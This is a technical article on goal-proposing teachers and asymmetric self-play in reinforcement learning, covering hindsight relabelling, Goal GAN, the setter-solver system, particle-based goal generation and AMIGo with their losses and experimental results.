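# Goal-proposing teachers and asymmetric self-play in reinforcement learning

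## How one part of an agent can set goals for another

Goal-proposing teachers are a family of reinforcement learning methods in which one part of the system, the setter, chooses goals and another part, the solver, learns to reach them. Papers also call the setter a teacher, generator, Alice, proposer or conjecturer, and the solver a student or Bob. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Ordinarily an engineer writes one reward for one task, and the agent becomes good at that task only, whereas a goal-proposing teacher gives it many goals to practise on.

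Researchers split a system this way mainly because an untrained agent often gets no reward on a hard task, and so has nothing to learn from.

### A robot and a point on the floor

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, on an open floor 10 metres square. The robot starts in the middle, receives a point on the floor as its goal, and has 500 time steps to bring the centre of its body within 0.5 metres of that point. Its state consists of 41 numbers, including its position and the angles and speeds of its joints. Each action drives eight joints.

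Training a separate policy for every point would be impractical, so the robot has one goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input next to the state and chooses actions to reach that goal. An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s, while a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also depends on the goal g. Practice on one point then helps with its neighbours, because the same network is used for both.

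The goal space is the set of goals the setter can express. For the Ant, it is the square of floor, so two numbers specify any goal. The designers fix this set in advance, so the setter cannot learn to propose a goal outside it, such as standing on two legs.

A success test decides whether the robot has reached its goal. Let f(s) be the part of the state that gives the robot's position. The test is then

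r = 1 if the distance between f(s) and g is at most 0.5 metres, and r = 0 otherwise.

A survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures achievement. The pairing is sensible because the numbers (4, 3) are not a goal until a rule defines what counts as reaching them.

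Goals don't have to be places. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 goals for the computer game Craftax, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. A program can check each goal from what the agent observes. One state may satisfy several of these goals at once, and many different states may satisfy the same goal, whereas each position of the Ant corresponds to exactly one point.

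### Why random goals teach so little

The Ant's reward is sparse because the robot earns it only by reaching the goal, with no credit for getting closer. The simplest way to practise is to draw goals at random from the whole floor. Suppose the untrained robot's random movements never take it more than 1 metre from the start. It can then satisfy only goals within 1.5 metres of the start, a disc of about 7 square metres on a floor of 100. The robot therefore earns nothing on about 93 of every 100 random goals, whatever it does, and nothing on most of the other 7, because it must also happen to move in the right direction.

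An attempt that returns zero does no harm if other attempts at the same goal do better, because the learning algorithm compares attempts and makes the actions in the more successful ones more likely. When every attempt returns zero, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the policy doesn't change. Florensa and colleagues found that uniform random goals did very poorly for this reason. In their second course, many of these goals are also unreachable, meaning that no policy could achieve them, not just that the present solver can't. The course puts the Ant in a U-shaped maze 6 metres by 6, inside the same 10-metre square, so at least 64% of the square lies outside the maze, where the robot can't go.

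The chance of hitting a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the number of steps needed, as Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tried random actions on three simulated robot-arm tasks, one of which was fitting a peg into a hole, and had no success in 600,000 attempts at each. Better algorithms have not removed the difficulty. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran PPO, a standard algorithm, with sparse rewards and no help. It solved the simplest of their mazes in a few runs and never solved any of their other tasks.

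Engineers often reward a robot for getting closer to its goal, which they call reward shaping, but this is easy to get wrong. When Florensa's group gave the Ant a penalty equal to its distance from the goal, the robot learned to stay still. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tried several distance-based rewards on a robot arm that had to move a box or a puck, and none of them produced a working policy. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push was penalized more than leaving it alone. In a maze, a wall may also block the straight line to the goal.

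### Hindsight relabelling

Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed a different remedy and illustrated it with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm would learn almost nothing from the miss, but it is useful to know that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Hindsight relabelling applies this idea to stored attempts. Suppose the Ant aims for (4, 3) but ends up at (0.8, −0.3). The system keeps the record of the attempt, with its zero reward, and adds a copy with (0.8, −0.3) as the goal. When it runs the success test again, the copy passes, and the policy learns from it how to reach (0.8, −0.3).

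Relabeling past experience with a different goal is valid because the goal influences what the robot does but not how the floor and the joints respond. It requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions taken for another purpose. It also requires a success test that the system can rerun for any goal, and a way to determine which goal a given state satisfies.

A toy problem shows how much the relabelled copies help. The agent must turn a row of n bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of progress until the whole row matches. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, and an attempt of 40 steps visits at most 41 of them. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits on its own and for 50 bits with relabelling. The robot arm failed completely at pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box to a point in the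 air without relabelling, but succeeded almost every time with it. Matthews and colleagues call the method ubiquitous in tasks where the reward is a yes or a no at the end.

Relabelling works on attempts the agent has already made, and doesn't decide where the agent goes next. If the engineers keep setting distant goals, a policy that has never reached one keeps moving almost at random, so the states it reaches, and therefore the relabelled goals, stay close to the start. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a task in which the wanted goals lie far off along a line while the relabelled ones gather round the starting point. The network can generalise to goals somewhat beyond those it has met, which is how it copes with 50 bits in the bit-flipping task, but Pitis and colleagues stress that the agent must still come across the goal,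 or something sufficiently like it.

The lifting task shows a limit of relabelling. The inventors of relabelling could at first train an agent on this task only if half of the attempts began with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could drop this help if some goals lay on the table and others in the air. When Pitis and colleagues put every goal in the air, the relabelling agent failed. The higher they placed the goals, the less it achieved in reasonable time. The agent needed easier goals on the way to the hard ones, and in the original experiment people had supplied those by hand.

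### What a setter adds

A setter automates that supply by picking the goal that the solver will pursue in its next attempt. This choice influences which states the solver visits, while relabelling only changes what the solver learns from them afterwards. The two methods combine well, and Pitis and colleagues use both. The solver's curriculum is the order and mix of goals it trains on. For the Ant, a good curriculum would begin with points around its feet and spread outwards as the robot learned to walk. Many setters look for goals of intermediate difficulty, which the current solver reaches sometimes but not reliably, because only these goals give the algorithm both successes and failures to compare.

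There is evidence that a setter is not always necessary. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave their robot arm the same hard goal, the finished task, in every attempt. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses no reward and learns which later states tend to follow from which actions. The first success came after about 3,200 attempts on the easiest of the arm tasks and about 15,900 on the hardest. The method beat both a version with practice goals graded by people and a rival method that proposed its own subgoals. The researchers say they lack a clear theory of why it works. Their policy still trained on many goals taken from its own past experience, and it did worse when they restricted that training to the one goal. The method therefore needs no one to choose practice goals, but it still benefits from learning with varied goals. The case for a curriculum remains strong with more conventional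 learners. Pfammatter and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a four-legged robot to climb a box 0.7 metres high without a demonstration to learn from. Only their own curriculum succeeded. It grows intermediate goals outwards from the start and intermediate starting positions outwards from the goal. Plain PPO, randomly chosen goals and starts, and an older curriculum that moved only the starting position all failed.

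### Forerunners, and the word "autotelic"

The idea of a machine that invents its own exercises is older than most of these methods. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Schmidhuber starts from infant play. Infants make up small tasks, prefer the ones they can learn soon, and lose interest once they know the answer. His scheme searches for a new task and a change to the solver together. It accepts a pair only if the old solver cannot do the new task, the changed solver can, and the changed solver can still do every task accepted before. The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, and takes the first that passes. Setter and solver are products of this one search, and the setter receives no separate reward. Rechecking old skills to guarantee against forgetting can take far longer than finding a new task.

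SAGG-RIAC comes from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn by building robots that learn in similar ways. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) had a robot explore the space of outcomes rather than movements, so that it would learn to push a ball in ten directions instead of learning ten ways to push it forward. SAGG-RIAC's upper level picks a goal and its lower level tries to reach it, with a time limit in case the goal is impossible.

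The upper level divides the goal space into regions and records how close recent attempts in each region came to their goals. A region's interest is the size of the change in performance between the older and newer attempts. In a typical setting, the upper level takes 70 per cent of goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, 20 per cent from anywhere in the space, and 10 per cent from near the goal on which the robot did worst within an interesting region. Performance changes little in regions that the robot has mastered or can never reach, so the robot gradually practises less in both. A drop in performance also raises a region's interest, so the robot practises there again if, for example, damage to a leg makes it perform worse.

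Researchers in this tradition call such agents autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) define them as agents that can set their own goals and learn to achieve them from their own learning signals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) applies the word to language-model agents that write tasks for themselves in plain language. Colas and colleagues observe that engineers can often make an ordinary goal-conditioned agent autotelic by moving the goal generator inside it, so the label depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary.

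### Three questions for any design

Goal-setting systems can be told apart by what counts as a goal, what the setter is rewarded for, and how success is checked. The definition of a goal limits what the system can practise, and the setter's reward determines which of those goals it proposes. A setter rewarded for every failure by the solver could propose impossible goals, while one rewarded for every success could propose goals the solver already achieves. The setter and solver both learn from the result of the success check, so an error in it misleads both.

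The designers fix the rule for the setter's reward before training begins, but the goals the setter proposes keep changing. The rule may include a threshold that changes during training. In AMIGo, one of the four systems in the table below, the setter is rewarded for a success only if the solver needed at least a certain number of steps, and that number rises as the solver improves. In Goal GAN and Skew-Fit, the setter is a network that learns to imitate selected examples, so for these two systems "reward" means the quantity that training the setter increases.

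| System | What a goal is | What the setter earns its reward for | What checks success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | A position, such as a point on the floor | Goals that the solver reaches between 10 and 90 per cent of the time | A distance rule that the designers wrote |
| AMIGo | A cell in a grid world | Successes that take the solver more than a minimum number of steps | The game's own record of whether that cell has changed |
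| Asymmetric self-play | A state that the setter has itself visited | Goals on which the solver is slower than the setter was, or fails | A comparison of the solver's state with the setter's |
| Skew-Fit | A state, often an image, like those already reached | An even spread of goals, with extra weight on rarely reached states | A distance measure, for images between compressed versions of the two |

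## Generating goals that the learner reaches some of the time: Goal GAN and the setter-solver system

Goal GAN finds goals that its solver reaches some of the time and trains a network to generate similar ones. Florensa and colleagues wanted one policy that could reach every reachable goal. They measured progress by coverage, which they defined as the solver's probability of success averaged over goals. Their experiments average over reachable goals only, so a perfect policy scores 1.

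If P(g) is the present solver's chance of reaching goal g in the time allowed, the goals of intermediate difficulty are those with

0.1 ≤ P(g) ≤ 0.9.

The lower limit removes goals that yield almost no reward, and the upper limit removes goals the solver has mastered. The set of remaining goals changes as the solver improves. Measuring P(g) for every point on the Ant's floor would take far more attempts than the training itself, so Goal GAN measures only the goals it has just tried and uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to generalize from them to the rest. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. In Goal GAN, the generator turns random numbers into goals, and the discriminator scores those goals.

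The method assumes that practising some goals in an area helps with the others there, and that a policy trained on one area will occasionally reach goals just outside it. It also assumes that some policy can reach every reachable goal reliably. If even the best policy could reach a goal only 50 per cent of the time because of chance, that goal would never leave the band and the solver would keep practising it.

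### One round of training

A round starts with 300 goals, 200 from the generator and 100 from a store of old ones. The solver practises on them for 500 attempts, and the system computes its success rate on each goal. A goal gets the label y = 1 if that rate lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and y = 0 otherwise. The generator and discriminator then train on the labelled goals for 200 steps, and the generator produces the next 200 goals.

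The old goals stop the solver from forgetting what it has learned. A new goal enters the store only if its distance from every stored goal exceeds the success test's tolerance, which keeps the store from filling with nearly identical goals.

Most goals in Goal GAN get at most four attempts, so in practice a goal passes if it has produced at least one success and at least one failure. With four attempts, the possible success rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the limits reject only 0 and 1. Any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1 would give practically the same labels. Florensa and colleagues correctly describe the algorithm as very robust to these settings, but it is robust because the success rate is measured so coarsely.

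This rule often mislabels goals. If the solver's true chance of reaching a goal is 5 per cent, which is below the limit, four attempts will include a success about 19 per cent of the time, and the goal will pass. A goal with a true chance of 50 per cent fails to pass one time in eight. A goal that gets a single attempt can never pass, and 500 attempts spread over 300 goals average fewer than two per goal. The labels also lag slightly, because the system takes them from the practice attempts instead of testing the updated solver. Using three fresh attempts per goal improved learning only a little.

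### The loss and its extra term

Write D(g) for the discriminator's score of a goal, z for the random numbers that go into the generator, and G(z) for the goal that comes out. With E for an average, the discriminator minimises

E[ y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

and the generator minimises

E[ D(G(z))² ].

For a goal of intermediate difficulty, y is 1, so only the first term applies, and it pulls the score towards 1. For a rejected goal, y is 0, and the second term pulls the score towards −1. The third term also pulls the scores of newly generated goals towards −1. The generator learns to produce goals that score 0.

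A target of 0 is sensible because, without rejected goals, the generator reaches it by matching the kept goals. In a small patch of the goal space where kept, rejected and generated goals occur with weights k, r and q, the score that minimises the discriminator's loss is (k − r − q) / (k + r + q). When r = 0, this score is 0 exactly where k = q. Rejected goals lower the score, so the generator can reduce its loss by moving away from them.

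Goal GAN adapts this loss from the least-squares GAN, which has only the first and third terms. With those terms alone, the networks would learn only from the kept goals, and there may be few of them. The second term lets the networks also learn from the goals that were not kept.

An untrained generator would propose goals that the untrained solver could hardly ever reach, so every label would be 0. To avoid this, the system first lets the solver move about, records where it goes, and trains the generator to propose those places. Later, it adds random noise to each generated goal, so some proposals fall just outside the area of the previous round.

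### What Goal GAN achieved

Florensa and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds on the open floor and in the U-shaped maze. Goal GAN learned faster than uniform random goals, random goals with a distance penalty, SAGG-RIAC and an early version of asymmetric self-play. SAGG-RIAC learned more slowly because it chose more and more goals from areas it had already divided finely, which slowed its spread into new ones.

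The group also trained the generator on every goal from the previous round, whatever its label. The added noise still spread the goals outwards, but at a pace unrelated to the solver's progress, and the solver learned more slowly, so the labels do help. As an upper bound, the group used an oracle that drew goals uniformly from the reachable area, tested each one, and kept those in the band. The oracle needs orders of magnitude more attempts, and Goal GAN performed nearly as well.

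This is surprising, because only about 20 per cent of Goal GAN's training goals in the maze were of intermediate difficulty. Some of the others were old goals included on purpose, but many were too easy or too hard. These unsuitable goals probably did little harm, because attempting a goal it can't reach wastes the solver's time but doesn't teach it anything false. The exact criterion may also not matter much on these tasks. When the researchers chose goals by learning progress, the change in performance that SAGG-RIAC measures, instead of by intermediate difficulty, the Ant learned about equally well, although measuring progress took extra attempts.

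A third task tested whether the generator could track several separate clusters of intermediate-difficulty goals at once. The goals form these clusters because a point moves through a maze with several branching paths. Coverage was 0.014 after the first round, 0.53 after 10, 0.78 after 30 and 0.98 after 100.

In the last task, a point in a space of up to six dimensions could move only within a thin slab. The slab takes up a fifth of the space in two dimensions and less than a thousandth in six. The experiment ran for 200 rounds with five seeds. As the number of dimensions increased, training on uniformly random goals did badly because nearly all of them were unreachable, while Goal GAN lost much less coverage. Training with the distance penalty, which had led the Ant to stand still, solved this task perfectly because nothing blocks the straight line to the goal. A goal generator like this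 is therefore useful mainly where engineers can't write down a good measure of closeness to the goal.

### The setter-solver system

In all of these experiments, the environment stays the same from one attempt to the next. In *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) wanted a setter that would also work when the environment changes. They call a goal "valid" if it can be reached, and define its "feasibility" as the current solver's chance of reaching it.

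The setter-solver system has a third network, the judge, which learns from the solver's results to predict the solver's chance of success on any goal. Because the judge generalises across similar goals, the solver needs to attempt each goal only once, whereas Goal GAN needs repeated attempts at a goal to label its difficulty.

The setter receives random noise z and a requested chance of success f, and produces a goal S(z, f). During training the system draws f uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver practises on goals of every difficulty, not only those of intermediate difficulty. The setter learns by minimising the sum of three losses.

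**Validity** is the average of −log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f)) over goals g that the solver has achieved, whether or not it was aiming for them. This applies hindsight relabelling to the setter instead of the solver. The setter S is an invertible network, so the system can run it backwards from a goal to the noise that would have produced it. The loss is small when that noise has a high probability density p, which means the setter is likely to propose goals similar to those already achieved. The small random term ξ guards against overfitting.

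The **feasibility** loss is the average of (J(S(z, f)) − σ⁻¹(f))². J is the judge's prediction on the log-odds scale, and σ⁻¹ converts the requested chance, f, to the same scale. A chance of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 75 per cent becomes about 1.1. If the system requests 75 per cent and the judge predicts 50 per cent for the setter's goal, the loss is 1.1², or about 1.2. This loss changes only the setter's weights, so training can't reduce it by altering the judge's predictions.

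**Coverage** is the average of log p(S(z, f)), where p is now the density with which the setter produces that goal. The value is high when the setter keeps proposing similar goals, so minimising it spreads the proposals out. Coverage here means the variety of goals proposed, whereas for Goal GAN it means the share of goals mastered.

An optional fourth loss steers the setter towards tasks that people want done.

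The setter learned to generate goals of the requested difficulty. When the researchers requested success rates of 25, 50 and 75 per cent on a simple colour task, the solver's actual rates were close to these but slightly higher, presumably because the judge and setter lagged a little behind the solver's progress.

### What happened when the group removed a loss

The main test takes place in a simulated L-shaped room with furniture and coloured pillows. The solver sees the room as an image and chooses one of 45 actions 15 times a second. Its goal is a colour, and it succeeds if the average colour of a small patch in the centre of its view comes close enough to that colour within 500 steps. In a harder version, it must match two colours in neighbouring patches at the same time. To match a shade of green that isn't in the room, the solver may have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look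 at the line where they meet.

Nobody knows exactly which colours are reachable, because shadows and averaging affect them. The group therefore tested solvers on all the colours the setter could express, most of which are unreachable, and reported each score as a percentage of the best score any solver achieved. These percentages compare methods, but don't measure what share of the reachable goals a solver has mastered.

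Several combinations of the losses worked with a single colour, but with pairs of colours, removing any one of the three made performance substantially worse. In a third task, a grid world called alchemy, the validity and coverage losses were necessary. The feasibility loss was not, though it made the results more consistent. Each condition had only three runs, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

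The training records for the colour pairs help explain the results. Without the coverage loss, the setter's proposals were less varied early on and became even less varied later. With the coverage loss alone, the proposals were almost as varied as possible, but most were impossible or too hard for the solver at that stage. The validity loss fell quickly at the start and then rose slowly. The group considers this healthy because a record of achieved goals is most useful to the setter before it has learned much about the task.

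### Why the setter must see the room

In a second version of the colour task, the program repaints the whole room and everything in it with two randomly chosen colours before each episode. In a red and yellow room the solver can find orange but not turquoise, and in the next room the reverse may be true. A setter that can't see the room can at best learn which colours are possible across all rooms, and most of those are impossible in the current one. The judge has the same problem, because turquoise might be easy in one room and impossible in another. Racanière and colleagues therefore gave both the setter and the judge the first image of each episode.

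Solvers did best with a setter that saw the room. They did worse with one that didn't, and much worse again with random goals.

In the alchemy task, four objects lie on a grid of 9 by 9 squares, each with two colours that change every episode. The solver picks up an object by walking over it and can't put it down. If it picks up another, the two merge, and the new object takes the higher value of each colour component. The goal is an object with particular colours. When the setter saw the grid, the solver performed almost as well as one trained on goals drawn from the true set of possible tasks. Neither was perfect, which suggests the remaining weakness was in the solver. When the setter didn't see the grid, performance tended to peak and then decline.

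The designers gave no reward unless the solver had picked something up. Otherwise, the setter could have converged on trivial goals. None of the three losses would have prevented this, because a trivial goal that the solver has achieved counts as valid and the judge can rate it accurately.

A setter that can see its surroundings doesn't always learn to use that information. When the group added more objects and colours to the alchemy task, even the setter with a view of the grid could not learn to propose feasible goals reliably. In the repainted room, the solver learned faster when the group shrank the setter's image to 4 by 4 pixels, which left little but the two main colours. This worked because the designers already knew which information the setter needed.

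Racanière and colleagues also compared their system with Goal GAN. The two did about equally well when the goal was a place in the room, but Goal GAN did worse on colours, where it drifted towards goals that were too easy. The researchers suggest that Goal GAN's discriminator used most of its capacity to learn which colours were possible. They had reimplemented Goal GAN on their own distributed system, with a different store for old goals, and ran it three times per task. The comparison is good evidence that Goal GAN is hard to transfer to a new setting, but weaker evidence of how well a carefully tuned version would do.

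### Replacing the generator with moving particles

Both designs train a neural network to generate goals for a solver that keeps changing. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) replaces the network with 100 candidate goals, called particles, which move around the goal space during training.

A success predictor, much like the judge, learns from recent attempts. A second model learns the outline of the region that the solver has visited, as a guess at which goals are reachable. Together they define a target density p(g), which is high where the predicted chance of success is near 50 per cent and the goal lies inside the outline. Each particle x_i then moves by a small step in the direction

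(1/m) Σ_j [ k(x_j, x_i) ∇ log p(x_j) + ∇ k(x_j, x_i) ],

where m is the number of particles and k measures how close two of them are. The first part moves particles towards higher values of p, and the second pushes close neighbours apart. Without the second part, all the particles could gather at a single good spot. The solver draws its practice goals from the particles.

Castanet and colleagues compared this method with Goal GAN and with MEGA, Pitis and colleagues' method of choosing rarely reached states as goals. They used four small mazes with a moving point, an ant maze and three robot-arm tasks, with four seeds each, and measured coverage, the average success over reachable goals. The particle method did clearly better where walls broke up the goal space. When the arm had to push a block around walls on a table, the particle method reached a coverage of 0.8 within 10 million steps,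 while MEGA barely reached 0.5. In the ant maze and on a task of lifting a block into the air, where the goal space is smoother, the methods performed about equally. Goal GAN was the weakest overall, partly because its generator kept proposing points outside the maze.

In a further experiment, the group kept the new target density but used a GAN to sample from it, and the results were very similar to those of Goal GAN. This suggests that Goal GAN's weakness on these mazes was the adversarial generator more than the idea of intermediate difficulty.

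The particles also help when the environment changes. Once the solver appears to have mastered every goal, the target density is flat and the particles spread out evenly. If a new wall then makes some goals harder, the solver soon fails at a goal from a nearby particle, the predictor lowers its estimate of success there, and more particles move to that area. In tests that added walls during training, this method recovered its earlier performance, while MEGA and Goal GAN levelled off below theirs.

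The group proves a version of this. Under idealised conditions, every reachable region wider than √d / (m^(1/d) − 1) times the width of the explored space will eventually contain a particle, where m is the number of particles and d is the number of dimensions of the goal space. With 100 particles, this threshold is about 16 per cent of the width in two dimensions and 48 per cent in three. From five dimensions upwards it exceeds 100 per cent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. All of the experiments had goals of two or three dimensions, which the group names as a limitation.

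### Goals of intermediate difficulty in 2025 and 2026

The same three researchers, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, later turned to goals that are images in *Imagine Beyond!* (2025). Their system uses a network to compress pictures of a maze or a robot arm into short codes, then draws candidate goals from these codes. They tested several rules for choosing among the candidates, with six seeds each. Choosing only goals with a predicted success rate between 30 and 70 per cent, a narrower band than Goal GAN's, gave worse coverage than not choosing at all. A smooth preference for goals near 50 per cent gave better coverage. Under the smooth rule, a goal rated at 50 per cent gets only about four and a half times the weight of one rated at zero, so the solver still tries some goals it is predicted to fail. The researchers' explanation is that exploration depends on those attempts. Noisy proposals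 and mistaken labels may have partly protected the original Goal GAN from this problem.

Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid the GAN, which they consider unstable and too dependent on a good starting set of goals. Their network predicts which states tend to follow a given state and action, using a mixture of bell curves. At the start of an episode, the system draws about a thousand candidate goals from the mixture and computes the mixture's density at each one. It discards the candidates with the lowest and highest densities and picks one of the rest at random. Density serves as a proxy for the chance of success, since a state that comes up often is probably easier to reach than one that rarely does.

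In a maze with 72 goals, the best run with this method reached a coverage of 0.272, against 0.188 for goals drawn uniformly. A variant that favoured denser candidates and adjusted the cut-offs to the solver's recent success reached 0.351. Favouring denser candidates without adjusting the cut-offs gave only 0.154, worse than uniform goals. Each figure comes from the best run in a search over settings, with runs limited to 150,000 steps, and the method has many more settings to search over than the uniform baseline. The experiments did not include Goal GAN or any other curriculum for comparison. The method looks promising, but the experiments are too small to establish its advantage.

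Many recent systems still set goals of intermediate difficulty but don't use a learned generator. *Prepare to Turn* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to run through a series of points. Its program draws each point from a range of distances and turning angles, widens the ranges when the robot reaches more than 80 per cent of its goals, and narrows them when it reaches fewer than 20 per cent. This method is enough when engineers already know what makes a goal harder, but it would be less useful in a branching maze, where a nearby point may be the hardest to reach.

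*Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) deals with a robot that bends cables and similar objects into a wanted shape. The system tries out candidate shapes in a learned simulation and keeps those for which the policy's average error is slightly above the tolerance for success. It then picks a varied set of these for real practice. Measuring the error gives more information than counting successes, but it needs a sensible measure of distance, which Goal GAN was designed to do without.

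Other systems ensure that goals are reachable by taking them from states that have already been reached. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) picks goals from recorded demonstrations to suit the agent's current ability. Its main limitation is that it must reset the environment to the starting states of those demonstrations. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* builds its curriculum by adapting a path-planning algorithm, and it also needs no learned generator.

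*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a curriculum with a fixed range of success rates as one of the baselines for its own method, in which a language model helps to judge which goals are feasible and which will be useful later. When goals are written in plain language, finding the feasible ones is a large part of the problem. *MAGELLAN* (2025) built a space of 19.5 million such goals, of which 92 per cent were impossible. For its experiments it used a smaller set, in which 80 per cent of the goals were impossible, and chose among them by predicted learning progress.

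*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses Goal GAN's limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in a system that prepares an agent for tasks not yet specified. The agent trains in grid worlds with several rooms and objects that react with each other. It gets a series of episodes in each world and learns to improve from one to the next, so the system rates a goal by how often the agent reaches it in the last few episodes, after it has had time to adapt. The setter, a second agent, explores each world first and earns reward for visiting states that a predictor rates as hard to reach. The system then picks a practice goal at random from the visited states that the predictor places within the limits.

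After this training, the agent reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals within 20 episodes as an agent that moved at random or one trained by DIAYN, an older method that rewards an agent for developing distinguishable skills. Pappalardo also tested the parts of the method separately, with four seeds. The limits helped when the exploring agent moved at random, and the best results came from versions in which the exploring agent looked for hard goals. But in two of the three sets of tasks, the agent earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks.

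The choice of goal space also made a large difference. Two versions used the same rule for choosing goals, but in one a goal was a count of each kind of object in the grid, and in the other it was the exact layout of the grid together with the agent's position. On a separate test that involved unlocking a door, the agent trained on counts scored 0.75 and the one trained on layouts scored 0.02. The agent trained on layouts did better in some empty rooms, where the task is only to reach a location.

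## Paying a teacher when the student succeeds slowly: AMIGo

Goal GAN and the setter-solver system grade a goal by how often the solver reaches it. AMIGo (adversarially motivated intrinsic goals), introduced by Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues in *Learning with AMIGo* (2020), grades it by how long the solver takes. The setter receives a reward when the solver succeeds slowly and a penalty when the solver succeeds quickly or fails.

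Campero's group also had a different aim, which was to solve one target task at a time rather than master the whole goal space. The reward for each target task was so sparse that the solver would rarely find it alone. The proposed goals are only practice, and the experiments measure the reward on the target task.

### One tile as a goal

The target tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles on a grid of tiles. Each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or chest. The solver can turn, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and open doors and chests. In all six tasks it must find a key to reach a ball in a locked room. In the harder mazes the key is inside a chest and another ball may block the door. The layout changes every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

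At the start of an episode, the setter, a neural network, receives the whole grid and picks one tile as the goal. The solver reaches the goal if the content of that tile changes before the episode ends. It can change the content by stepping onto the tile if it is empty, taking a key from it, opening a door there or dropping an object on it. If time remains after the solver succeeds, the setter picks another tile.

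A solver that reaches the goal after t steps earns

1 − 0.9 t / t_max,

where t_max is the maximum length of an episode. It earns nothing if it fails. If t_max is 200, success after 20 steps earns 0.91 and success after 100 steps earns 0.55. The game rewards the target task by the same formula, and the solver receives the sum of the two.

The setter's reward depends on a threshold, t*:

+0.7 if the solver reaches the goal in t* steps or more, and −0.3 if it gets there sooner or never.

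The threshold rises by one whenever the solver has ten slow successes in a row. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the original settings as a starting threshold of 7 steps and a maximum of 100. In early trials, a fixed threshold also led to harder and harder goals, but the right value depended on the size and complexity of the task.

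### Why slow and reliable success pays best

Let p be the chance that the solver reaches a particular goal slowly, meaning in t* steps or more. The setter's expected reward for proposing that goal is

0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3.

The setter's expected reward is highest when p = 1, meaning the solver reaches the goal slowly every time. The reward of 0.7 and penalty of 0.3 came from a search over settings. They may affect how steadily the setter learns, but any other reward and penalty would rank the goals in the same order. Four examples with a threshold of 20 steps show that selection by success rate ranks goals differently.

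| What the solver does | AMIGo's setter earns, on average | Goal GAN's limits of 10 and 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds, in 5 steps | −0.3 | Reject the goal |
| Always succeeds, in 30 steps | 0.7 | Reject the goal |
| Succeeds half the time, in 30 steps | 0.2 | Keep the goal |
| Never succeeds | −0.3 | Reject the goal |

AMIGo's setter gets the most reward for a goal that the solver reliably reaches but only slowly, which Goal GAN would discard as mastered. The solver can still learn from this goal because faster routes bring more reward and the algorithm can compare attempts of different lengths. Once the solver needs fewer than 20 steps, the setter's reward for that goal drops from 0.7 to −0.3, and the setter learns to propose other tiles.

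The rule for raising the threshold also depends on how reliably the solver succeeds. If every goal had a 90 per cent chance of a slow success, it would take about 19 goals on average to get ten in a row. At 50 per cent, it would take about 2,000. A setter that proposed goals at the edge of the solver's ability would therefore hardly raise the threshold.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a clumsy solver may take a long time to reach a nearby tile. This helps early in training because an untrained solver wanders and reaches some nearby tiles slowly, so the setter can start learning before the solver can do anything difficult.

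The group calls this arrangement "constructively adversarial", because the teacher is rewarded when the student succeeds slowly but penalized when it fails. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) makes the contest zero-sum, so the teacher gains what the student loses. An impossible task would then earn the teacher the most reward, and the paper concedes that a simple teacher may not settle on tasks of suitable difficulty. Pappalardo's exploring agent has a similar incentive, but a separate selection step removes the goals that are too hard. AMIGo's teacher may name any tile, including one that the student can't change, and it learns to avoid such tiles only through the penalty.

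### Six tasks, five runs each

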